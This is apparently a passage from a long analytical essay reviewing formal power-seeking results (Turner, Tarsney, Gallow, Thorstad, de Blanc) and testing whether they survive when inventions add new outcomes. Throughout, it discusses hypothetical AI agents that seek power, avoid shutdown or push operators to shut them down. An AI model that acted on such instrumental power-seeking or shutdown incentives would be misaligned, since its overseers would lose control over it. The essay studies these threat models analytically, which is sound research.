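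A modeller could count the rooms floor by floor and take the limit, which again gives B 2/3. But if the modeller lists the same rooms by alternating two from A with one from B, the limit gives A 2/3. The set of rooms doesn't determine which order is right. Ordering the rooms by how long the agent needs to reach them would be sensible, and an agent with γ below 1 in effect does this. The comparison then depends on how fast the agent can climb and build, which the theorem about long-run averages doesn't take into account.

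### A log of past actions

In an online discussion with Turner, a critic of the theorems pointed out that a modeller can add a log of everything the agent has done to any model. The log affects nothing else in the model, but it ensures that two different sequences of actions never lead to the same state, so the graph of states becomes a tree. If the agent has the same number of actions in every state, the tree branches equally at every point. If the rewards of different states are also independent draws from one distribution, all states have the same POWER.

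Suppose an agent has two buttons and three presses. If it presses left first, it ends up in a locked cell, where further presses do nothing. If it presses right first, its second press takes it to one of two rooms and its third does nothing. The three possible endings are the cell and the two rooms, and pressing right first is best in 2/3 of the rankings of these endings. Now suppose a camera films the buttons, and the state includes the film. There are eight possible films, four that begin with a left press and four that begin with a right press. Each first press is now best in exactly half of the rankings, and a patient agent has POWER 4/5 after either one, even though the cell is just as confining as before.

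Turner agreed that for most goals over the logged states, no action is generally useful. He explained that goals that refer to the log can reward any behaviour. For example, a reward of 1 if the log begins with a certain sequence of presses, and 0 otherwise, makes that sequence optimal. The goals of the original model all ignore the log, and if a modeller carries them over to the enlarged model, pressing right is still better for 2/3 of them. Turner expects the goals people want to give agents to have some structure like this, so he still expects agents to seek power in practice.

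The critic replied that a log is a tiny part of the world and that adding one shouldn't make instrumental convergence disappear. Adding one may not even be necessary. If the laws of nature are deterministic and reversible, one can work out every past action from a complete description of the present, except where two actions have identical effects. The large-set defence uses such complete descriptions. A finite world must eventually run out of space for the record, since t presses of two buttons produce 2^t histories, but with exp(10^122) states that would take more than 10^122 presses.

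Turner's best point against the critic is that the imagined log keeps recording choices after the agent has been blown up, whereas a real camera would have none left to film. Physical records therefore don't make shutdown as good as survival. But they do make a cell as good as a factory if the agent has the same number of buttons in both, even though most people would call the agent in the factory far more powerful.

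Turner also gives a general answer to worries about how states are described. The critic had suggested that a single state might really be a million states that look alike to us. In Turner's Pac-Man version, "game over" might stand for five googolplex different states, a googolplex being 10 to the power 10^100. If it did, most reward functions would favour dying at once. But Turner argues that whether it does is a matter of fact. An agent encodes its observations and actions in some particular way, and once those encodings are in place, the world determines what follows each action. An agent that receives the game's screens doesn't receive five googolplex different screens when it dies.

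Another participant objected that this only moves the choice to whoever designs the agent. A designer could encode Pac-Man in three states, one for the start, one for death and one for surviving indefinitely, and survival would then keep no more options open than death. Turner granted that different designs lead to different models, but argued that anyone predicting an agent's behavior has to start with beliefs about its design, and that those beliefs then determine the model.

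For Pac-Man this is convincing, because the screen shows the whole game. Turner's argument requires that what the agent observes next depends only on its current observation and its action. A robot in a workshop doesn't usually meet this condition. If its camera has 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, it can receive only 2^10,000 different images, and every future invention will look like one of them. But these images are not states of a Markov decision process (MDP), because two closed boxes can look the same when one holds a tool and the other is empty, and different things will happen when the robot opens them. Turner thinks his point carries over to models in which the agent sees only part of the state, but the theorems are about MDPs.

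His answer is also hard to reconcile with the large-set defence. If the agent's encoding determines the states, a jet engine is a separate state only for an agent that can tell it from a heap of metal. The model then leaves out nearly all physical configurations, because no agent distinguishes them. The encoding can also change, since an agent may build a microscope or learn a new concept. To keep the set from ever growing, a defender has to use physical configurations, and then has no reply to the critic's log. Relying on the encoding lets the defender ignore the log, but the defender then has to explain what happens when the encoding changes.

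### Both sides of the Dreamland dilemma

Thorstad's Dreamland, the sealed network of harmless states that replaces shutdown, relies on the same freedom of description to make agents safe. Its states could stand for harmless internal processes such as counting sheep, and the agent can move between any two of them in one step. In Turner and colleagues' example with eight states, a Dreamland of only three states would be enough to contain a copy of the right-hand side, provided that the agent can also stay where it is. A larger Dreamland makes the majority larger. If the corridor with three rooms had an extra exit to a Dreamland with 27 places to stay, one of those places would come first in 27/30, or 90%, of the rankings. With 297 places, it would be 99%.

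If most agents would enter Dreamland, people could make them safe by teaching them about it, as Thorstad suggests. This safety would be strange, because most goals would also give an agent a reason to stop working and enter Dreamland. If the way in were a shutdown button, most goals would give the agent a reason to get its operators to press it.

A better reply starts from the fact that Dreamland has to run on some computer. An agent that stays outside and can build computers could build a second Dreamland of the same size and settle there later, or build a bigger one. For a patient agent, the outside world then contains a copy of Dreamland along with everything else, so most reward functions favour staying out. The designers can respond with a larger Dreamland, but they can't always stay ahead of what the agent could build. If Bao and colleagues are right, a computer of a given size has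 a limited number of distinguishable states, and the world around it has more. So Thorstad's remedy works, if at all, for agents that can't build very much. But defenders who use this reply must assume that a second set of sheep-counting states adds to what an agent could want, and few people will believe that.

The other response to the dilemma is that a sophisticated agent would value the Dreamland states about equally. Thorstad has "considerable sympathy" for this response, but thinks it gives up the counting argument. In his 2024 paper, he adds that the defenders would then have to discuss in substance how agents evaluate states, and could no longer use most of Turner and colleagues' results.

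This overstates the loss, because the defenders can merge all the Dreamland states into one and apply the theorems to the smaller model. The rest of the model stays the same, since the Dreamland states all lead to the same places. In the corridor, the merged Dreamland comes first in a quarter of the rankings, as a single shutdown state would, and one of the three rooms comes first in the rest. The count therefore still holds, but only after somebody has decided which differences between the Dreamland states matter.

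Thorstad is right that the decision to merge Dreamland's states doesn't come from the theorems. If a reward function gives all of those states the same value, most of the shuffled versions in its orbit will not, because shuffling moves some of the outside rewards into Dreamland. Merging the states amounts to allowing only the shuffles that keep Dreamland together. Anyone who makes that restriction has to explain why Dreamland's states belong together and the outside world's states don't. The defenders can easily do this for sheep, but it is harder for the products of an inventive agent, some of which will be new in important ways and others only in colour.

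### A million tokens

Suppose an agent has a machine that stamps brass tokens with serial numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. It can make one token, with any number it chooses, and put it on a shelf permanently. Another agent has a workshop where it can build one of ten different machines, including a pump, a loom and a printing press. If each final outcome gets an independent reward, the agent with the tokens has POWER of 0.999999 and the agent with the workshop has about 0.91. Few people would say that the first agent is more powerful, or that it has much power at all.

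The absurdity comes from assuming that serial numbers affect reward as much as the difference between a pump and a loom does. POWER doesn't require this assumption, since it can use any distribution of goals. Let the reward for a token be the sum of a part that all tokens share, uniform between 0 and 0.99, and a part that depends on the serial number, uniform between 0 and 0.01. With a single token available, POWER is 0.5. With a million, the agent can pick the one with the highest reward, but POWER rises only to about 0.505. The orbits handle this case less well, because they include shuffles that make the rewards for different serial numbers differ as much as those for any other states.

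The distribution is still an assumption about goals. It would be wrong for a collector of rare numbers, or if the numbers had further effects. Suppose the machine cuts keys instead of stamping tokens, and each key opens a different one of a million safes with different contents. The keys differ as slightly as the tokens do, but a modeller can't merge them, because they lead to different futures. An agent that can cut any of these keys has gained a good deal of power, although it can make no more objects than before.

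## How does a goal value states that did not exist when it was set?

An agent that builds a room with no entry in its reward vector needs a value for that room before it can tell whether the work was worthwhile. A modeller can draw the value at random, compute it from features the new room shares with the old ones, or translate the new room into the old model and use the value there. Depending on the method, the same room can be very valuable to most agents or worthless to all of them.

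### Drawing a value at random

The workshop made door A the better choice because every room, old or new, had its own independent random value. Under this assumption, the share of goals that favour the new rooms doesn't depend on how the values are distributed, as long as there are no ties. If an agent has ten rooms and can build 990 more, the best of the 1,000 will be a new one for 99% of goals, whether values run from 0 to 1 or from 1 to infinity. But this only determines what agents would choose if they gave up nothing to get the new rooms. How much they would give up depends on how far the best of 1,000 draws exceeds the best of ten.

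If n values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected largest is n/(n + 1), the same as a patient agent's POWER with n places to stay. By symmetry, the n values cut the interval into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, so the largest value lies on average 1/(n + 1) below 1.

Now let the values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x). Lifetimes have this distribution when things fail at random without ageing. If n light bulbs of this kind are burning, the first failure takes 1/n on average. The remaining n − 1 bulbs are as good as new, so the next failure takes another 1/(n − 1), and so on. The last bulb therefore fails after

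1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

on average, and this is the expected best of n draws.

A Pareto distribution has a heavier tail, so very large values are more common. With exponent 2, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x² for any x above 1. The expected best of n draws follows from a theorem in Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), which treats inventions as draws from a distribution of productivity. Let Z be the best of the n draws and F̄(x) the chance that a single draw exceeds x. For any continuous distribution whose tail falls steadily, the distribution of n·F̄(Z) approaches that of an exponential random number ε with mean 1 as n grows. Here F̄(Z) is 1/Z², so n/Z² is close to ε and Z is close to √(n/ε). The average of 1/√ε is √π, so the expected best is about √(πn).

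The units of value are arbitrary, so these averages are hard to compare directly. For a fairer comparison, suppose an agent has ten rooms it hasn't yet looked into and can gamble on building 990 more. If it fails, it will have only one room left. The last column gives the chance of success above which the gamble is worth taking.

| Distribution of values | Expected best of 1 | Of 10 | Of 1,000 | Chance of success needed |
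|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 82% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 2.93 | 7.49 | 30% |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 2 | 5.68 | 56.1 | 7% |

If values are uniformly distributed, ten rooms already give the agent most of the value it could ever get, so it should risk nine of them on a venture to create more only if success is very likely. With Pareto-distributed values, it should take that risk even on a venture that fails more than nine times out of ten. The incentive to create options therefore depends on the tail of the value distribution, which can't be determined by counting states.

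The exponential and Pareto cases violate the power-seeking theorems' assumption that rewards are bounded. Turner and colleagues define POWER only for bounded rewards to ensure that the average exists. It exists in both of these cases, but a Pareto distribution with exponent 1 has an infinite mean. Bounding the rewards does little to limit the incentive to create options, though. Capping the Pareto values at a million satisfies the assumption but lowers the expected best of 1,000 draws by only about 0.001. An agent gains little from new options once it has some near the upper bound, but that bound can be very high.

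Jones's work is relevant to which tail is realistic because inventors combine things, so the number of draws can grow very fast. If each of N ingredients can be included in a recipe or left out, there are 2^N recipes. Most of them may be worthless. Jones repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof, that most combinations are like chicken ice cream. But every new ingredient doubles the number of draws. With exponential values, that adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the expected best, however many ingredients there were before. With uniform values, ten ingredients already bring the expected best within 0.001 of the maximum.

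Jones also looks for evidence in patents. If productivity had a Pareto tail, each successful idea would be a large improvement, and a constant flow of ideas would sustain steady growth. With a thinner tail, the flow has to keep rising. Inventors in the United States received about 40,000 US patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which is consistent with a Pareto tail. But by 2019 the figure was 186,000. Jones interprets the long-run rise as support for the thinner tail, but acknowledges that legal changes may have altered what counts as a patent.

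But an invention's value to an agent depends on the agent's goal as well as the invention's productivity. Jones points out that the logarithm of a Pareto draw has an exponential distribution, so an agent that cares about the logarithm of output faces the thinner exponential tail even when the productivity of inventions follows a Pareto distribution. An agent that wants only one cup of coffee may gain nothing from inventions drawn from either distribution.

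Independent draws also cause a problem whatever the tail of the distribution, because they give every trivial variant of a state a new chance at a very high value. This is why the agent with a million brass tokens had more POWER than the agent with a workshop.

### Goals that depend on features

People usually set goals in general terms, such as a warm house or a lot of steel, rather than state by state. These goals already apply to houses and steelworks that nobody has designed yet. A model of such a goal can describe each state by a few numbers, called features, and assign each feature a weight. The value of a state is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight, so a new state has a value as soon as somebody measures its features.

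Take two features, say energy and steel, so that each option is a point in the plane. The agent can have neither (0,0), one unit of energy (1,0) or one unit of steel (0,1). Let its goal be a random direction, an arrow of length 1 at an angle θ from the energy axis, with all angles equally likely. The three options are then worth 0, cos θ and sin θ. Energy is the best option for angles between −90° and 45°, steel is best between 45° and 180°, and for the remaining quarter of goals, which dislike both, the agent does best with nothing. Averaging the best value over all angles gives

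(1.707 + 1.707 + 0)/2π ≈ 0.543.

The average best value can be found more quickly with geometry. If a rubber band is stretched around pins placed at each option, it encloses the convex hull of the options. A shape's support function is the farthest it extends in a given direction. *Random Convex Hulls and Extreme Value Statistics* (2009) explains how the nineteenth-century mathematician Cauchy found a convex shape's perimeter by adding up its support function over all directions. *The convex hull for a random acceleration process in two dimensions* (2011) adds that a hull extends as far in any direction as the points inside it do. The average best value is therefore the length of the band divided by 2π. Here the band forms a triangle with perimeter 2 + √2, which gives 0.543 again.

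Suppose the agent invents a process that yields one unit each of energy and steel, adding the option (1,1). The triangle becomes a square of perimeter 4, and the average rises to 0.637. Only the quarter of goals that put positive weight on both energy and steel benefit.

Many other inventions would add nothing. A process that yields 0.3 of each puts a pin inside the triangle, where it doesn't touch the band. For any goal, one of the corners is at least as good. A million more ways to get one unit of energy would also add nothing, because they all land on the same pin. One process that yielded ten units of energy would stretch the band to 21.05 and raise the average to 3.35. Under this kind of goal, new options matter if they go beyond the old ones in some direction, however many there are.

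This is an illustration rather than a general theorem about inventors, and its result depends on its assumptions. It assumes that an agent is as likely to dislike steel as to want it. If all weights had to be positive, with the angle uniform between 0° and 90°, the option (1,1) would benefit every goal and raise the average from 0.90 to 1.27. The example also assumes that more of a feature is always better or always worse. This isn't true for an agent that wants its room at exactly 20°C, and for that agent an invention inside the band could be the best one yet. The modeller could make this goal fit the scheme by using distance from 20°C as the feature, but would then be choosing features to suit the goal.

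Turner reached similar conclusions about his own theorems. In later posts he argued that most shuffles of a reward function are implausible as goals because they follow no simple rule. People reward a Pac-Man program for eating dots and a football-playing program for scoring, so these rewards depend on a few observed features. He therefore shuffled the weights on those features instead of the rewards of individual states.

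In his small example, an agent can go left to two final states or right to three. His conjecture about unequal sets, applied to states, gives the right side 3/5 of each orbit. Both final states on the left show a triangle, while those on the right show a circle or a star. If the goal depends only on shape, going right is at least as good for 2/3 of the ways to assign the weights. Basing the goal on features can also weaken the tendency to favor the side with more states. If the only features are being alive and being dead, a majority of 1,000 to 1 for survival can shrink to an even split.

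Sometimes the majority disappears altogether. In another of Turner's examples, the features are an agent's coordinates, and it can end up at (−1,−1) on the left or (1,1) on the right. If both weights are negative, it goes left, and swapping the weights changes nothing, since both are still negative. Turner applies this to video games, where an agent whose reward is a weighted sum of its resources will hoard if some weight is positive, but will learn to throw its resources away if all the weights are negative. According to Turner, a result about states carries over to features if swapping states and then reading off their features gives the same answer as reading off the features and then swapping those. Even then, the conclusion covers only the weights that somebody might plausibly choose, and the swapped weights have to be plausible too.

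### When an invention adds a feature

Some inventions create options outside the plane. Before radio, nobody had a reason to describe a place by its signal strength. Radio adds signal strength as a third axis. Every old option has the value 0 on that axis, and radio adds a new option at (0,0,1). The old goal has weights for energy and steel but none for signal strength.

The modeller could set the missing weight to zero. The new option is then worth nothing, like the option of having neither energy nor steel, and the average best value stays at 0.543. Alternatively, the modeller could keep the two old weights and toss a coin to make the third 1 or −1. With a weight of 1, radio is worth 1, which no old option exceeds, and with −1 the agent ignores it, so the average rises to 0.77. The original goal gives no reason to prefer either procedure. The coin toss is still a random draw, but for a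 feature instead of a state, and one draw for each new feature is easier to defend than one for every brass token.

An invention can also separate features that used to occur together. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes an AI system trained to value transparency when this meant explaining its reasoning clearly. Once systems can confabulate well, a clear explanation may misdescribe the reasoning behind an answer. Suppose clarity and accuracy had always gone together, and an explanation with both was worth 1. The old examples then determine only the sum of the values placed on clarity and accuracy, so a clear but inaccurate explanation could be worth 1, 0 or anything in between.

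The paper argues that retraining on new preferences won't solve this, because people will express them in the old vocabulary. That seems too pessimistic, since people did notice confabulation and can say what they think of it. But they can do so only after noticing it, which doesn't help predict beforehand what the agent will do.

### Translating the old goal

An agent could value a new state by finding the old states it most resembles, instead of looking for new weights. De Blanc (2011) worked this out for simple models in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He calls an agent's model of the world its ontology, and an ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its goal may no longer be well defined. His example is an agent with a goal about temperature, which classical physics defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum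 model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it is no longer obvious what the goal refers to.

One possible solution is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, since a new theory doesn't change the set of possible perceptions. De Blanc rejects this, arguing that builders care about changes in the world and that an agent might manipulate a signal that only represents those changes.

His own method uses a map φ from new states to old ones. The map may be uncertain, so it sends each new state y to a probability distribution over old states x. The new value of y is the average of the old values under that distribution:

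U′(y) = Σ_x φ(x | y) U(x).

To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let the old and new models simulate each other. One map translates a state in the new model into the old one, the old model predicts an action's effect, and the other map translates that prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and chooses the maps that minimize the total.

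De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. A search program found several locally best pairs of maps, and de Blanc kept the best result of ten runs. This result matches the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and the cells next to the ends with their old counterparts. It sends the middle cell to the second or the third old cell, with probability about one half each. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand in the second cell, the new second cell would be worth 1 and the middle cell about 0.5.

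The formula values a new state as an average of old values, so no state an agent invents can be worth more than the best state in its old model. An agent that set out to find the warmest cave would have to treat central heating as a mixture of caves, and could value it no more highly than the best cave. In the plane of energy and steel, the method puts every new option inside a rubber band stretched around the old ones.

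In the two-door example, the method's answer depends on the map φ. If φ sends all four new rooms to the old room behind A, they get that room's value, and B remains the better door for most goals. If φ sends at least one new room to each room behind B, the agent can get any value behind A that it could get behind B, so A is never worse. φ depends on how the rooms are connected and what the agent's sensors show there, which may have little to do with how much the agent would like the rooms.

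In some cases, the structure of the model doesn't determine how to translate a goal. Suppose the old model contains one state in which an original painting hangs on the wall and another in which a perfect copy does. If the two states look the same and respond to every action in the same way, a map to the new model that swaps them fits as well as one that doesn't. A collector's goal then has two translations, one of which ranks the copy above the original.

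Readers raised further doubts in an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One thought it was too early to look for an algorithm while the philosophical problems were so hard. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives a different result when the two distributions are swapped.

Another critic imagined an agent on a line with positions 0 to 9 that values each position by its number. The agent then discovers that the line has 100 positions. If the map sends each group of ten to one old position, the agent has no reason to move from 93 to 99, since both count as 9. The critic would prefer to divide the new number by ten, so that 99 is worth 9.9, more than anything in the old model. A map that gives each new position a probability of matching each old one could smooth out the steps, but it still couldn't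 assign a value above 9. Dividing by ten requires further assumptions about what goals are usually like, such as that similar states have similar values, and the agent's designers would have to supply them.

De Blanc presents his method as a starting point and lists much that it doesn't cover. It assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions never change, but inventors can add to both by building things such as telescopes and cranes. He also suggests a broader version of the problem, in which a single model contains all the states but the designer has given values to only some of them, and the agent has to generalise to the rest.

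Translation is better justified for some features. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a quantity in one model must be computable from the quantities in another, provided that both models make the same predictions about some observations. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any large enough chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one chunk from another. They prove that a quantity with both properties can be computed from any other model that makes the same predictions about the chunks and also accounts for what they have in common.

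They also prove that only such quantities have this guarantee. A rival model might use the complete state of a single chunk as its explanation, so the temperature must be computable from that state alone. An agent with a goal about temperature could therefore keep that goal when its theory of physics changes, as long as the old and new theories agree about the relevant observations.

The guarantee covers only features the agent already had, so it doesn't supply a weight for radio. Wentworth and Lorell also note that quantities of this kind don't always exist, and an invention can remove one. An agent with a heat pump could heat one half of its room and cool the other, and the room would no longer have a single temperature for the goal to refer to.

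## Which power-seeking results survive when the set of outcomes grows?

Most power-seeking results since 2021 still assume a finite list of outcomes. Results that compare what an agent can do in two positions may still hold when the list grows, but results that count goals require a new count each time, unless the goals depend on something that doesn't change.

### Gaining options and losing none

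Tarsney's decision trees have points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens next, and a finite number of outcomes at the ends. Each strategy results in a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. An agent's power at any point depends on the set of lotteries it can choose from there.

Tarsney considers agents that maximise expected utility, with randomly drawn utilities. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, give every region of possible goals some probability, and almost never produce an agent that values all outcomes equally. He assumes nothing else, so the utilities need not be independent. He calls a kind of power weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two positions is always at least as likely to choose the more powerful one as the other, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it is certain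 to.

The simplest case is inclusion, where one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more. Tarsney proves that inclusion is strictly convergent. The extra lotteries can't make the agent worse off, because it can ignore them. The agent can randomise among its strategies, so the lotteries available from the smaller position form a convex set. For any lottery outside that set, some goals rank it above every lottery in the set, and agents with those goals choose the position that offers more.

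Survival is roughly an example of inclusion. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, and a surviving agent can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing. Free information is another example, since the agent can always act as if it hadn't learned anything.

The argument also applies when an agent invents something without giving anything up, such as by learning how to build a pump. The modeller has to add the pump to the list of outcomes, but every old lottery is still available, with a probability of zero for the pump. The new position is therefore at least as good as the old one for any goal, even if the list is infinite. The assumption that goals are random matters only for showing that some agents are strictly better off.

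Most inventions have drawbacks, though. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that even a longer menu takes more time to choose from and may cause resentment among those with shorter ones. Tarsney accepts that inclusion will rarely if ever rank a real agent's options, since most choices give something up.

Inclusion also depends on how the modeller describes outcomes. In what Gallow calls a grand-world decision, no outcome follows from two different acts, because each outcome records what the agent did or what happened soon afterwards. An agent that learned to build a pump but never built one would reach a different outcome from an agent that never learned, so neither position's outcomes would include the other's. The log of past actions had a similar effect on the Markov model. Gallow thinks real decisions are of this kind, because an agent that wants to calculate digits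 of π may object to any interruption. Inclusion is useful only for agents that don't care how an outcome came about.

On a fixed list of outcomes, a more demanding kind of power called interiority gives a stronger result. Tarsney proves that interiority is absolutely convergent. For example, an agent might be certain to end up with a pump, a loom or a printing press. In the weaker position, each has a probability of 1/3. In the stronger one, the agent can raise the probability of any one of them to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the three prefers the stronger position and would accept a small risk of something worse to reach it. The weaker position's lotteries lie inside the stronger position's set of lotteries, with room to move in every direction.

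When a radio is added to the list, an agent that wants only a radio has no reason to prefer either position if neither can produce one. If the stronger position can produce one, an agent that dislikes radios and values the other three things equally still has no reason to prefer it. Tarsney's conditions allow such goals to be fairly common. For example, if half of all agents want exactly one of the four things, picked at random, and the others have independent uniform utilities, then one agent in eight wants only a radio. If neither position can produce one and these agents toss a coin, one in sixteen of all agents will choose the weaker position, which almost no agent would have chosen before the radio was added.

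Interiority holds on the longer list only if even the weaker position leaves some chance of a radio. If only one position makes an invention possible, interiority fails and inclusion is the most that can hold.

### When an invention uses something up

An agent has a boat and a cart, and will use only one of them in the end. It could take the boat apart and build a kiln or a loom from the timber. It would then have three possible outcomes instead of two, but inclusion wouldn't apply, because the agent could no longer sail.

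Tarsney defines another relation for such cases, permuted inclusion, which lets the modeller relabel outcomes before comparing the two positions. Here the kiln can stand in for the boat. He proves that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger position as the smaller one. If the values are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the boat is the best of the four outcomes for a quarter of goals, the cart for another quarter, and the kiln or the loom for half. Agents that like the cart best are indifferent. If they toss a coin, 5/8 of all agents take the boat apart.

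The result is only weakly convergent, because adding options to a position sometimes doesn't lead any more agents to choose it. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives three outcomes the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so the lower position contains a copy of the upper one plus another lottery. But agents go up if they prefer the first outcome to the second and down if they prefer the second, so the split is still even. The additional lottery helps only agents that would have gone down anyway.

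A relabelled version of interiority is strictly convergent, but it also requires the weaker position to give every outcome on the list some chance of occurring.

Adding outcomes can also reverse permuted inclusion. Suppose someone finds a way to convert the boat into a houseboat or a ferry. An agent that keeps the boat now has four possible outcomes, while one that takes it apart still has three. The share of random agents that take it apart falls from 5/8 to 5/12. The workshop behind door A caused the same kind of reversal.

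### No single scale of power

Tarsney proves that, under his assumptions, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents, so giving each position a power score would not avoid these reversals.

In his proof, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. The other lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With four outcomes, the first position gives each remaining outcome a probability of 1/3, and the second gives the favoured outcome 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome does better in the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome does better in the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3. A random draw can consist almost entirely of either kind of agent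 and still meet Tarsney's conditions, so neither position can rank higher for all such draws.

Even with 100 outcomes, which position is better depends on the agents' goals. Agents that are easy to please get 1 from the first position and 0.990 from the second, while agents that want only one outcome get 0.010 and 0.029. Whether a random agent would rather invent a smoke alarm, which protects against one bad outcome, or a telescope, which makes one good outcome more likely, also depends on the distribution of goals.

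Tarsney also considers taking the highest probability the agent can give each set of outcomes, then averaging over all the sets. This average would rank all positions, but by the same proof it couldn't always predict choices. It would also be awkward to apply to an inventor, since each new outcome doubles the number of sets.

He thinks power predicts behaviour better for agents that have a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and a position close to it is almost as good. But absolute power is relative to a list of outcomes. An agent with absolute power over ten outcomes loses it as soon as the list gains one that the agent can't produce. To keep it, the agent would have to be able to produce every new outcome as soon as anybody thought of it. Inventors usually need time to make an idea work, so agents can't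 have absolute power while the list keeps growing.

That loss may not matter much to the agent. Suppose the list grows from ten outcomes to twenty and the agent can still produce only the original ten. If each outcome's value is independent of the others, the agent cannot produce the best outcome for half of all goals. But if those values are uniform between 0 and 1, it still gets 0.91 on average, compared with 0.95 if it could produce all twenty. Tarsney himself suggests that absolute power may be impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough.

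### Choices that lead to more choices

Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent would do if we knew nothing about its desires. He represents the agent's desires by assigning a random number to each of a finite set of possible worlds. The numbers are independent, and each is distributed symmetrically around the same average. In a single choice between two acts, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either. If an agent chose only whether to build a workshop, with no later choices, half of such agents would build it.

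A bias appears when the agent will choose again later. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes, with values drawn from the same normal distribution, the first has a one in ten chance of being the best, so the agent waits on the first day with 90% probability. The probability is the same whether the agent commits to a plan at the start or decides again each day, because nine of the ten plans begin with waiting, and an agent that decides each day compares today's prize with the best of the nine to come.

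The bias is large in this game, but Gallow gives no general figure for it. His smaller figures are for a separate bias towards acts that leave less to chance. In his example with three acts, the agent's probabilities of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%. He warns that a choice can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to say it. He concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" the view that superintelligence will probably lead to catastrophe.

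If an invention adds 90 prizes to the end of the queue, the probability that the agent waits rises to 99%. If taking the first prize instead opened a workshop with 20 other prizes, the agent would take it with a probability of 70%, because taking it would lead to 21 of the 30 prizes. So Gallow's result still holds as a bias towards whichever act leads to more later choices on the current list. An endless queue has no best prize, so an agent that waits for one gets nothing. Gallow's result doesn't cover this case because it assumes a finite set of worlds.

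The bias also doesn't depend on the extra choices being safe. Gallow imagines an agent that can end the game safely or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice each time it survives. A random agent that commits to a plan is much more likely to play than to stop, because most plans begin with playing. An inventor with this bias might prefer a laboratory that could explode to a safe, empty room.

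The bias towards leaving less to chance is even more sensitive to the list. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each world, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act certain to lead to one world scores 1. If the modeller then discovers that this world covers 100 equally likely variants, the same act scores 0.1.

### Changing the target instead of the outcomes

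Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider any procedure that takes a setting, θ, and determines how likely the agent is to end up in each set of outcomes. The agent doesn't have to maximise anything, and θ can be a reward function or the number that comes up on a die. A setting favours set B over set A if it makes the agent more likely to end up in B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single shuffle turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n shuffles do this and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then in every orbit (the group of settings that shuffling can turn into one another), at least n settings favour B for each one that favours A.

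For example, a player in Pac-Man might roll a die and walk into the ghost only on a 1. Swapping the 1 for any other number saves the player, so it survives on five of the six numbers. A player that walks into the ghost on every roll isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The theorem's conclusion depends on whether the modeller shuffles the rewards of moves or of final outcomes. Suppose an agent assigns a reward to each of five moves and makes the one with the highest reward. One move is to climb down a ladder, and the other four are fatal. Excluding ties between the ladder and the best fatal move, at least four fifths of the reward assignments favour a fatal move. Shuffling the rewards of final outcomes can give the opposite result, because there may be far more ways to end up alive than dead.

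Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple and collects items. In one version, every possible screen has its own reward, and the agent seeks the best screen it can reach after 1,000 steps. There are far more screens outside the first room than inside it, so most reward functions favour leaving. That majority depends on which screens are possible. If the first room had an easel on which the agent could paint a million different pictures, the majority would shrink, and with enough possible pictures, most reward functions would favour staying.

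In another version, the reward depends only on the items the agent holds at the end, with one weight for each of the four kinds. The easel makes no difference, because pictures don't count toward the reward. The argument assumes that all weights are positive and different and that the agent can reach a sword in another room. If training produces an agent that stays in the first room, the key there must have a larger weight than the sword. Swapping the two weights produces an agent that leaves.

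This version works much better when the set of outcomes grows. Four weights have at most 24 orderings, however many screens there are, so the orbits would stay finite even in an endless temple, and the counting problem in the building without a top floor wouldn't arise. Turner and Tadepalli note that their theorem doesn't assume a finite environment, although they don't yet see how to apply it when there are infinitely many states and the agent sees only part of each one.

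The result can still fail if an invention adds a weight. Suppose players discover a lamp in the first room that goes out if anyone carries it away. An agent that values the lit lamp above everything else will stay, and swapping the weights of the key and the sword won't make it leave. The modeller would have to look for a new shuffle.

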